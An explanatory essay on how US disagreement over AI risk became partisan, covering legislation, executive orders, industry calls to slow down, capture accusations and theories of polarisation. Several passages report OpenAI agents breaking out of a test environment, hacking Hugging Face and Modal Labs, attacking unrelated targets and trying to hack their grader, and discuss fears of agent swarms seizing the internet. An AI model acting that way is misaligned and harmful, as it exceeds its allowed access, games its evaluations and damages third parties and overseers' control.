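# Why disagreement about AI risk in the United States turns partisan, and how it could be investigated instead

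## The dispute over AI risk in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Americans disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, which of its dangers deserve attention first, and how far the federal government or the states should regulate the companies that build it. In 2023 and 2024 the disagreement cut across the two main parties, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress worked on the subject together. By June 2026, among members of Congress who had taken a public position, most Republicans were favourable to AI and most Democrats were critical of it. Republican and Democratic voters were much closer in their views than their representatives were.

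Much of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build the American ones, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Many of these models can work as agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.

### The risks at issue

People who argue about "AI risk" may have any of at least six dangers in mind.

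- Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and that nobody can stop or correct them. During a test at OpenAI, models broke out of their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.
- Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI's help, such as breaking into computers or making fake intimate images of someone. Congress acted against such images in the Take It Down Act, which drew only two votes against it in a 409–2 tally.
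- Job loss worries politicians whose constituents may blame them for it. Chellie Pingree, a Democratic representative from Maine, made that point to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.
- Bias is unfair treatment by an AI system, for instance software that ranks job applicants lower because of their race or sex. Conservatives also use the word for chatbots whose answers lean to the left.
- Harm to children covers, among other things, chatbots that give dangerous replies to young users. Opponents of a federal block on state AI rules argued in 2025 that it would threaten children's safety online, as K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported.
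- Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, burden their neighbours with electricity demand, water use and noise. In Gallup results from May 2026, 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

A person can take one of these dangers seriously and dismiss another, as President Donald Trump has done with cyberattacks and loss of control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), his executive order of 2 June, directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into them. On 13 September, a day after a prominent warning about loss of control, reporters asked Trump whether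 the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said "we could put guardrails" on it, but that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a different mix of views. He worries that a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the whole internet within six to twelve months, but he also thinks that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. A homeowner may hold another mix, dreading the data centre planned nearby but regarding rogue agents as science fiction.

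Different AI risks also need different remedies. Rules about electricity connections do not protect children who talk to chatbots, and a test of a model's hacking ability will not reveal discrimination in hiring. A politician's stance on AI in general therefore does not show what they think about each danger, and two politicians with opposite stances may still agree about a particular one.

### From a joint task force to the 2026 midterms

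In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Congress was then looking for its own bipartisan approach. In February 2024 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced a task force on AI and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Eric Burlison on the right.

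On 17 December 2024 the task force delivered a 253-page report with 85 nonbinding recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, later told NOTUS that all 24 members had put their names to them. In a joint release, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, Lieu wrote that finding consensus across party lines had not been easy, and that "we don't know what we don't know". Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu each paired innovation with protection for the public. This suited both parties, partly because it left open how strict the protection should be.

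Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on his first day. On 23 January he signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". That July, three of his officials, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, wrote in the administration's AI Action Plan that "the AI race is America's to win". Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress".

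The main legislative fight of 2025 was over pre-emption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making their own rules. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on most state and local AI regulation, but the Senate struck it from Trump's budget bill on 1 July. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order worried officials in California, which had enacted more such laws since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Pre-emption also had some Democratic support. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft that combined national safety guidelines with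 a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because, PBS reported, he did not want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as powerful, based on their skill at cyber attack. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars reading this provision as authority for compulsory licensing.

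Alarm grew over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar, suspected a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain.

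On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on safety controls and audits. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump also faced more local political pressure, as opposition to data centres had become a problem for Republican candidates, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) in The Straits Times.

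Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, described the result as a political rebuke to Trump. Trump can still veto federal legislation, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

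### Division within the parties and between them

A country can be deeply split over an issue without splitting along party lines, if each party contains the same range of opinion. Basu (2026) showed in *Washington's AI paralysis* that some of that range survived within both parties in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked for something far milder, a select committee with subpoena power. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him AI development must slow down. John Thune, the Senate's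 Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

Party affiliation can come to predict opinion through polarisation or sorting. Polarisation happens when two groups, here the two main parties, move towards opposed positions on an issue. Sorting happens when people join the party that shares their view, or adopt the view of the party they already support, without views overall becoming more extreme.

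An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate their worry about AI from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party averages (D, R) | All 200 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 at 4, 50 at 6 | 50 at 4, 50 at 6 | 5.0, 5.0 | 100 at 4, 100 at 6 |
| After sorting | 20 at 4, 80 at 6 | 80 at 4, 20 at 6 | 5.6, 4.4 | 100 at 4, 100 at 6 |
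| After polarisation as well | 20 at 4, 80 at 9 | 80 at 1, 20 at 6 | 8.0, 2.0 | 80 at 1, 20 at 4, 20 at 6, 80 at 9 |

The first row would become the second if thirty of the calmer Democrats and thirty of the more worried Republicans changed parties, or if they stayed in their parties and changed their answers. Either way, the country as a whole is exactly as worried as before, and nobody is further from the middle. In the third row, most people have moved far from the middle. A pollster who reported only the share of each party scoring above 5 would get 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans in both the second and third rows. Telling the two apart requires a measure of how strongly people hold their views, preferably with the same question asked over several years.

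Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. Suppose the answers about AI stay as they are in the first row, but each party's average rating of the other's supporters falls from 40 to 15 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody has changed their mind about AI, but people may well have become more likely to disbelieve a warning because of who gives it.

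Politicians and voters can also divide at different speeds. In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS produced a rough measure for Congress by collecting public statements and bills and sorting 256 members as positive, critical or mixed about AI (her party figures add up to 255). Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the view most common in the other party. Mathur calls the method subjective, and it leaves out more than half of Congress. She also emailed every member to check the label. So many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed", while the only Republican request came from an office that wanted to count as very positive. The figures therefore reflect in part how members wish to appear, and Democrats were less comfortable than Republicans with a firm position.

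Voters seem less divided by party than politicians. On 10 and 11 June the AI Policy Institute, a Washington organisation, polled 1,007 likely voters on a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour. The twelve-point gap is a real disagreement, but majorities of both parties supported the review, and most Republicans backed something firmer than the voluntary review their president had ordered the week before. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one question in one poll, and respondents could approve of a review in the abstract without having to accept any drawbacks. The pollsters also didn't ask voters about what Mathur tried to establish about politicians, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. Still, Mathur noted that voters in both parties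 mostly oppose local data centres, even though their representatives divide over AI more generally.

### What is at stake if the dispute hardens

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much danger to accept for how much benefit, or how heavily to weigh competition with China. Elections are a reasonable way to settle these questions. Other parts are about facts, such as whether a swarm of agents could spread across the internet within a year, or whether data centres raise household electricity bills. Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, has accused some Democrats of "convincing themselves" that AI raises those bills. Investigators can make progress on factual questions, though slowly and with large uncertainties. Once people know which answer their party favours, they have a reason to adopt it before anyone has investigated, and to distrust the investigators if they reach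 a different answer.

There were signs of this in September 2026. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would expose their warnings as regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". His dare is a fair test of the companies' sincerity but not of the danger, since companies can be right or wrong about their technology whatever their motives. Democrats also have a motive to oppose the companies that would apply whether the models were safe or dangerous. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, told NOTUS that the industry's visible ties to Trump make its companies "very easy enemies" for a party that wants to oppose everything his administration does.

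Agreement between the parties does not guarantee good judgement, and the cooperative years produced many recommendations but few laws. But the members of the task force could at least admit in public how much they did not know. That is harder for a politician whose party already has an answer. A mistake could lead to rules that hold back a useful technology because of a danger that never arrives, or leave the country without rules when the danger does arrive.

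## Why alarm about AI is contested

Between July and December 2026, people who build frontier models publicly asked several times for help slowing down. Few people in Washington believed the requests were sincere. Officials close to President Trump saw them as a bid for market power, and writers on the left suspected a financial motive. Conservatives and libertarians disagreed about whether the companies or the government posed the bigger threat. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

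Public statements show which arguments people chose to make. They are weaker evidence of what the speakers believe, because executives also have to think about their investors, and politicians about their voters.

### The request to slow down

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Senior executives also signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 by 2 August, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted governments to prepare a way to slow development,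 but did not ask anyone to slow it yet.

A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation and had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

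In June, Amodei argued for mandatory tests of the most dangerous AI capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident made him fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet as a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

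He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November he published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed five legal requirements, which Parekh (2026) summarised in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*:

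- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, without waiting for a public release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
- Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, would check that its safety practices work as described.
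- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Parekh thought the second and fifth requirements together came close to a licence to train. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but named no government role or means of enforcement.

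OpenAI itself disclosed the July attack, so there is little dispute that it happened. The takeover of the internet is a forecast. Amodei wrote only that a swarm could be capable of it by some time between March and September 2027, so he could be right even if no takeover happens that year. A better test would be to give the strongest models of 2027 a large sealed network and see whether they can seize machines and keep them. If they failed, his timetable would be wrong. If they could do it but never tried, over many runs that rewarded cheating, his fear of misalignment would be much less justified. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Amodei as writing that the search for evidence must be one that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

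No test can settle how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his view a year's delay would mean more deaths. Some people who fear AI more than he does think he accepts too much danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small, and called even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate".

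### The administration's answer

David Sacks replied to the first essay on the evening it appeared. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as AI czar in March but still helped lead the president's council of science advisers. He told the companies that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to two things they wanted in return. The first was relief from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". The second was an approval process that would supersede product liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined AI companies. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic".

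House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar line on television the next day. He said that the companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe, and he opposed a moratorium (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Basu reported that Johnson would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but did not want Congress to rush into rules for something it did not yet understand. He proposed a meeting of the president, congressional leaders and heads of the companies. Kevin Hassett, another of Trump's advisers, said that the administration would prefer the private sector to run any slowdown, but that it was studying a kill switch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is nothing to worry about.

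An AI company can slow its own work without anyone's permission. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, so short delays were evidently feasible. Longer delays are harder because of what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose two developers both think that racing makes a disaster more likely. If one slows down, the other can take its customers, and the risk hardly falls because someone is still racing. So both race, even if both would gladly sign a deal to stop.

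Such a deal raises an antitrust question. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist who sides with Sacks, argued in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that Amodei wants the government to take part in talks between competitors about speed because such talks are "otherwise a Sherman Act problem", referring to the main US antitrust statute. Sacks called the need for permission a pretence, which would mean the companies could agree now, but he is wrong if Erickson has read the law correctly. The Justice Department could clear up much of this by stating in writing which safety agreements it would challenge.

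Sacks's confidence in liability also depends on the factual claim that the prospect of paying damages makes developers careful enough. This is more plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice than for a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. From 9 December 2026, European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. If developers there kept taking the same risks as before, that would be evidence against this claim.

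### The China argument

Trump summed up his objection as "Whoever wins AI wins," and Johnson also warned about China. The serious argument behind the slogan is that if the United States slows down and China does not, the dangerous systems will arrive anyway, and a government that Americans cannot vote out will own them.

Amodei accepts most of this and does not propose that the United States give up its lead. He disagrees with Trump about whether the country can slow down and stay ahead.

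If American companies are six months ahead and slow to half their former speed while Chinese companies keep up theirs, China catches up after twelve months. By then the Americans have gained six extra months for safety research, the same length as their original lead. If they slow down less, China takes longer to catch up, but the total gain is still six months, because every month of delay uses up a month of lead. The extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for would therefore require a lead of that length, or for China to slow down as well.

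Amodei's plan is to slow China through export controls that keep it from getting advanced chips, and through talks on safety. Although a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's talk of safety as a way for the company to strengthen its market position, it agreed that a slowdown could work only if both countries took part. The White House has taken a small step in that direction by moving towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

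Amodei's case would be much weaker if evidence showed that Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American chips or American models to learn from. Trump's position also has a weakness. If rivals can reproduce the best models within months, a country that slows down would soon lose its lead, but winning would not last long either. His slogan makes sense only if the first country to reach some level of AI can turn it into a lasting advantage, and nobody has shown that it can. How much danger to accept to stay ahead is a value judgement, and pollsters have asked voters versions of the question.

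### Critics on the left

Many of Trump's opponents distrusted the companies as much as Sacks did. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, that Coxon's resignation had set off a "mass panic", and that this was the worst possible setting for making policy. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, had added to the alarm by putting the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent.

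Wimbish and Dayen suspected that money was the real reason for the slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' funds quickly, and a company in that position gains if everyone agrees to spend less. They described the companies' plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization" and took Amodei's remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. They proposed enforcing existing laws instead.

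Company accounts could help to check the suspicion that financial strain explains why companies accept delays. Strain would be a poor explanation if companies with plenty of cash accepted the same delays, or if a delay cost more in lost sales than it saved in computing bills. The proposal to use existing law depends on what that law covers. Courts and regulators can act against a company whose product has injured or deceived someone, but it is less clear that they could stop a company from training a model it has not yet sold to anyone.

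Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, was more inclined to believe Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse, and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The November proposals partly address this objection, since they would let the government block a release or a training run.

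In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump "a fool" for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. So critics on the left disagree with each other about the danger. Wimbish and Dayen regard much of the alarm as hysteria, whereas Noah and Karpf want outsiders to write firm rules.

### Conservative critics and libertarians

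Some Republicans also want to restrain the AI industry. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme that advanced models would have to go through before release. A month later they introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate friends or partners. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In December 2025 he proposed state rules to give parents control over their children's use of chatbots and to stop data centres from raising residents' electricity bills.

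Both men see AI partly as a question of what a few rich companies should be allowed to do to families and towns. That value judgement differs from Amodei's because it would still apply if loss of control never happened. Their factual claims are also easier to check than his. Researchers can compare children who use AI companions with similar children who do not, and utility regulators can work out who pays for a new substation. If both groups of children fared equally well and the data centres covered their own costs, the case for these particular rules would be much weaker, but the case for testing frontier models would not change.

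Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, ruled out a moratorium but said on 13 September that the federal government needed "a much bigger role than the role that they're actually playing". Interviewers had just read him Johnson's remarks from that morning.

Libertarians distrust the regulator more than the industry. After the midterms, Londoño (2026) warned on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules. In that post, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño accepted that some concerns deserve a law, and argued that because any bill would have to survive Trump's veto, there was a chance for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation".

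The best argument for a light touch is that the harms of regulation are hard to see. People hear about a chatbot that hurt someone, but they can't point to a medicine or small company that would have existed under looser rules. Another argument is that, as Lawfare noted, many state and federal proposals treat AI as static, so their definitions may not fit future models. The libertarian prediction would look wrong if states with strict AI laws went on attracting as many new AI companies as similar states without them. Even if the prediction is accurate, a light touch suits mistakes that society can notice and correct, and the people who signed the July statement fear one that it could not.

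### Testing the capture argument

Several of these camps alleged regulatory capture. Their charge is partly about who would gain from the proposed rules and partly about whether the danger is real.

Audits cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue pays all of it. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote of the November proposals, adding that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Rules that require permission to enter a market tend to help companies already in it. Erickson pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly and that approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

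Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are another source of suspicion. Sacks said in July that branding Chinese open models as stolen technology would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The industry was divided. Days before the employees' statement, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging Trump to protect open-source AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

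How far these objections apply depends on how lawmakers draft the rules. Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting small companies that do not work at the frontier, and a law that did so would remove much of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. But it would also leave out small models, which VandeHei and Allen noted have long worried safety advocates, especially when users can download them and strip their guardrails. Congress would have to either exempt these models and accept whatever danger they pose, or cover them and put the burden back on small developers.

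Erickson's sharper criticism was that Amodei's September essay left out liability, which would burden Anthropic in a way that audits do not, because its cost rises with the damage a product does. Amodei included it in November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from lawsuits and from a patchwork of state rules would be unlikely to ask for this. But an essay is easy to write, and what Anthropic's lobbyists support once there is a bill will be better evidence of what the company wants.

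Suppose, though, that the critics are right and the companies would profit from every one of these rules. How much less should their warnings count as evidence? Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. She believes that a company would warn the public nine times in ten if the danger were serious and three times in ten if it were not. After hearing a warning, she should raise her estimate to about 43%. Now she learns that the company profits from alarm, and decides that it would warn nine times in ten either way. The warning then tells her nothing, and she should go back to 20%. She has no reason to go below 20%, because a witness who would say the same thing in any case is not evidence for the opposite. (How people really react to a source they distrust is a question for psychologists.)

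She should also look for evidence that does not depend on the companies' word. Hugging Face and Modal Labs were the victims of the July attack and had no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's models. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident, but Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, the evidence would still need examining, but by investigators without such ties.

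Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Erickson reported that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's message belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. This may help explain why so many people read the message, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). This is one man's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the companies' public warnings understate their private ones, the opposite of what a marketing campaign would do.

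Erickson discloses at the end of his column that he asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to draw the material together. Claude wrote nearly all of the column, including the conclusion that the affair looked like a campaign for capture. This is an awkward irony for Anthropic, but it adds no evidence, since the column's case rests on the facts it cites.

Defenders of the companies reply that firms that profit from AI lose by restraint, so a warning that leads to restraint goes against their interest and deserves more trust. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI stopped training for a time. Altman said he would not take OpenAI public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety".

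The reply has weaknesses. A company loses ground by slowing down only if its rivals don't, and in a joint slowdown the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presents this as a merit of his plan, which would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a critic can quote the same words as an admission of self-interest. Anthropic also set itself a milder limit than the one it wanted in law. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve the next, compared with the 60 to 90 days it proposed for everyone, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, as investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but it gives no sign that they expected the plan to hurt the company.

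The companies have therefore earned a little extra trust through their voluntary delays so far. They would earn more by accepting a rule that hurt them more than their rivals, for example by holding back a finished model while a competitor with better safeguards released its own.

The critics' use of finances has a flaw too. Karpf finds Anthropic's motives suspect because it is winning, with two profitable quarters in a row. Wimbish and Dayen suspect the companies because they burn through money, and Erickson notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever made an annual profit. A company that is ahead may want to freeze the race, and one that is short of cash may want a break from it. Both explanations are plausible, but if good and bad results both count as proof of a selfish motive, a company's finances can't be used to test whether it has one.

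### Five views and two parties

People who agree about one part of this dispute often disagree about the next, and neither party has a part to itself.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious enough to slow AI down? | Amodei; Bernie Sanders (independent, sits with the Democrats); Mike Rogers (Republican) | Trump and Sacks (Republicans); Wimbish and Dayen (left) |
| Does self-interest taint the companies' proposals? | Sacks and Erickson (right); Karpf, Wimbish and Dayen (left) | Amodei |
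| Should the federal government do more to make models safe? | Hawley and Cox (Republicans); Sanders; Chris Van Hollen (Democrat), who wants federal safety reviews; Amodei | Johnson and Sacks (Republicans) |
| Should states be free to set stricter rules? | DeSantis (Republican); Amodei | Trump; Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), for three years |

Progressives at The American Prospect and the president's former AI czar use nearly the same words about panic and cartels. A Republican governor and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both want states to remain free to act, which the president opposes. Even people who give the same answer may agree on little else. Sanders would ban superintelligence, which Amodei's company is trying to build.

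Distrust of AI companies also crosses party lines. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October both lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as "a monumental political liability". Amodei's November proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative National Review.

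The dispute looks partisan mostly because of Trump's position. His view is simple and well known, and Republicans such as Rogers and Cox must contradict him in public if they want to slow AI or give the federal government a bigger role. Basu found that Democrats in September agreed the matter was urgent but had "no comparable doctrine" about what to do.

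## Theories of how an issue becomes partisan

An issue can become partisan in at least five ways. One is that people take up a political leader's stance, and Trump's stance on AI can divide the country by party only if this happens. A new issue can also get caught up in an old quarrel, people can take positions that protect their standing among friends, organised groups can win a party over to their cause, and the two sides can want different things from government. Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, but they differ in who acts first and in what would reduce the division, so evidence can help tell them apart.

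### Party cues

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which supporters may follow without weighing the arguments. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reassessed the best-known theory of cues, which he had published twenty years earlier. In that theory, politicians and commentators take sides, and people who follow politics hear them and accept what comes from figures they trust. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever they have absorbed. Someone can therefore give a definite answer about AI without having considered any facts about it.

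Zaller illustrated this with a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. The war has no bearing on the climate, so people may have taken both opinions from the same leaders. Zaller warned that a survey taken at one moment cannot prove this, because well-informed people might have reached both views from their own values.

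Stronger evidence comes from comparing voters' views before and after an event. Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* did this for campaigns, wars and other upheavals in several countries. Even when an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them about it. More often they chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's views.

Zaller took from Lenz's work that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it", so a Republican might tell a pollster that fears of AI are overblown and still vote against a candidate who welcomes a data centre. Politicians' cues may also partly reflect public opinion, because politicians try to guess what voters will want. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy believed that voters would turn him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such depth of feeling.

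Following party cues also has a benefit. Levendusky (2009), in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters*, found that ordinary voters hold more consistent attitudes when the parties make their positions clear. Clear cues are useful to people who have no time to study AI, provided that someone in their party has studied it.

If cues from party leaders drive the division over AI, politicians should split first and voters later, starting with those who follow politics most closely. When a leader changes sides, supporters should too. Evidence that voters split before their leaders would count against the theory. In mid-2026, politicians were more divided than voters. This could be an early stage of the process, but the pattern would look the same if voters weren't following their leaders at all.

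### Issue ownership and the four triggers

The theory of cues does not explain why the leaders of the two parties take opposite sides. One explanation starts from issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better or cares about it more. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik 1996) predicted that candidates would emphasise the issues on which voters already prefer their party. Doing so may now have little effect on votes. *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era* found that reminders of such an issue shifted the voting intentions of pure independents but not of partisans.

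Neither party owned AI as an issue at first, so a politician who wants to campaign on it has a reason to present it as part of an issue their party does own. A Democrat might describe AI hiring software as a new form of racial discrimination, and a Republican might describe the AI industry as a weapon in the contest with China. Each description is a problem definition, the account of what is wrong that a policy debate starts from. Legislators who accept a definition also take on the allies and opponents that come with it.

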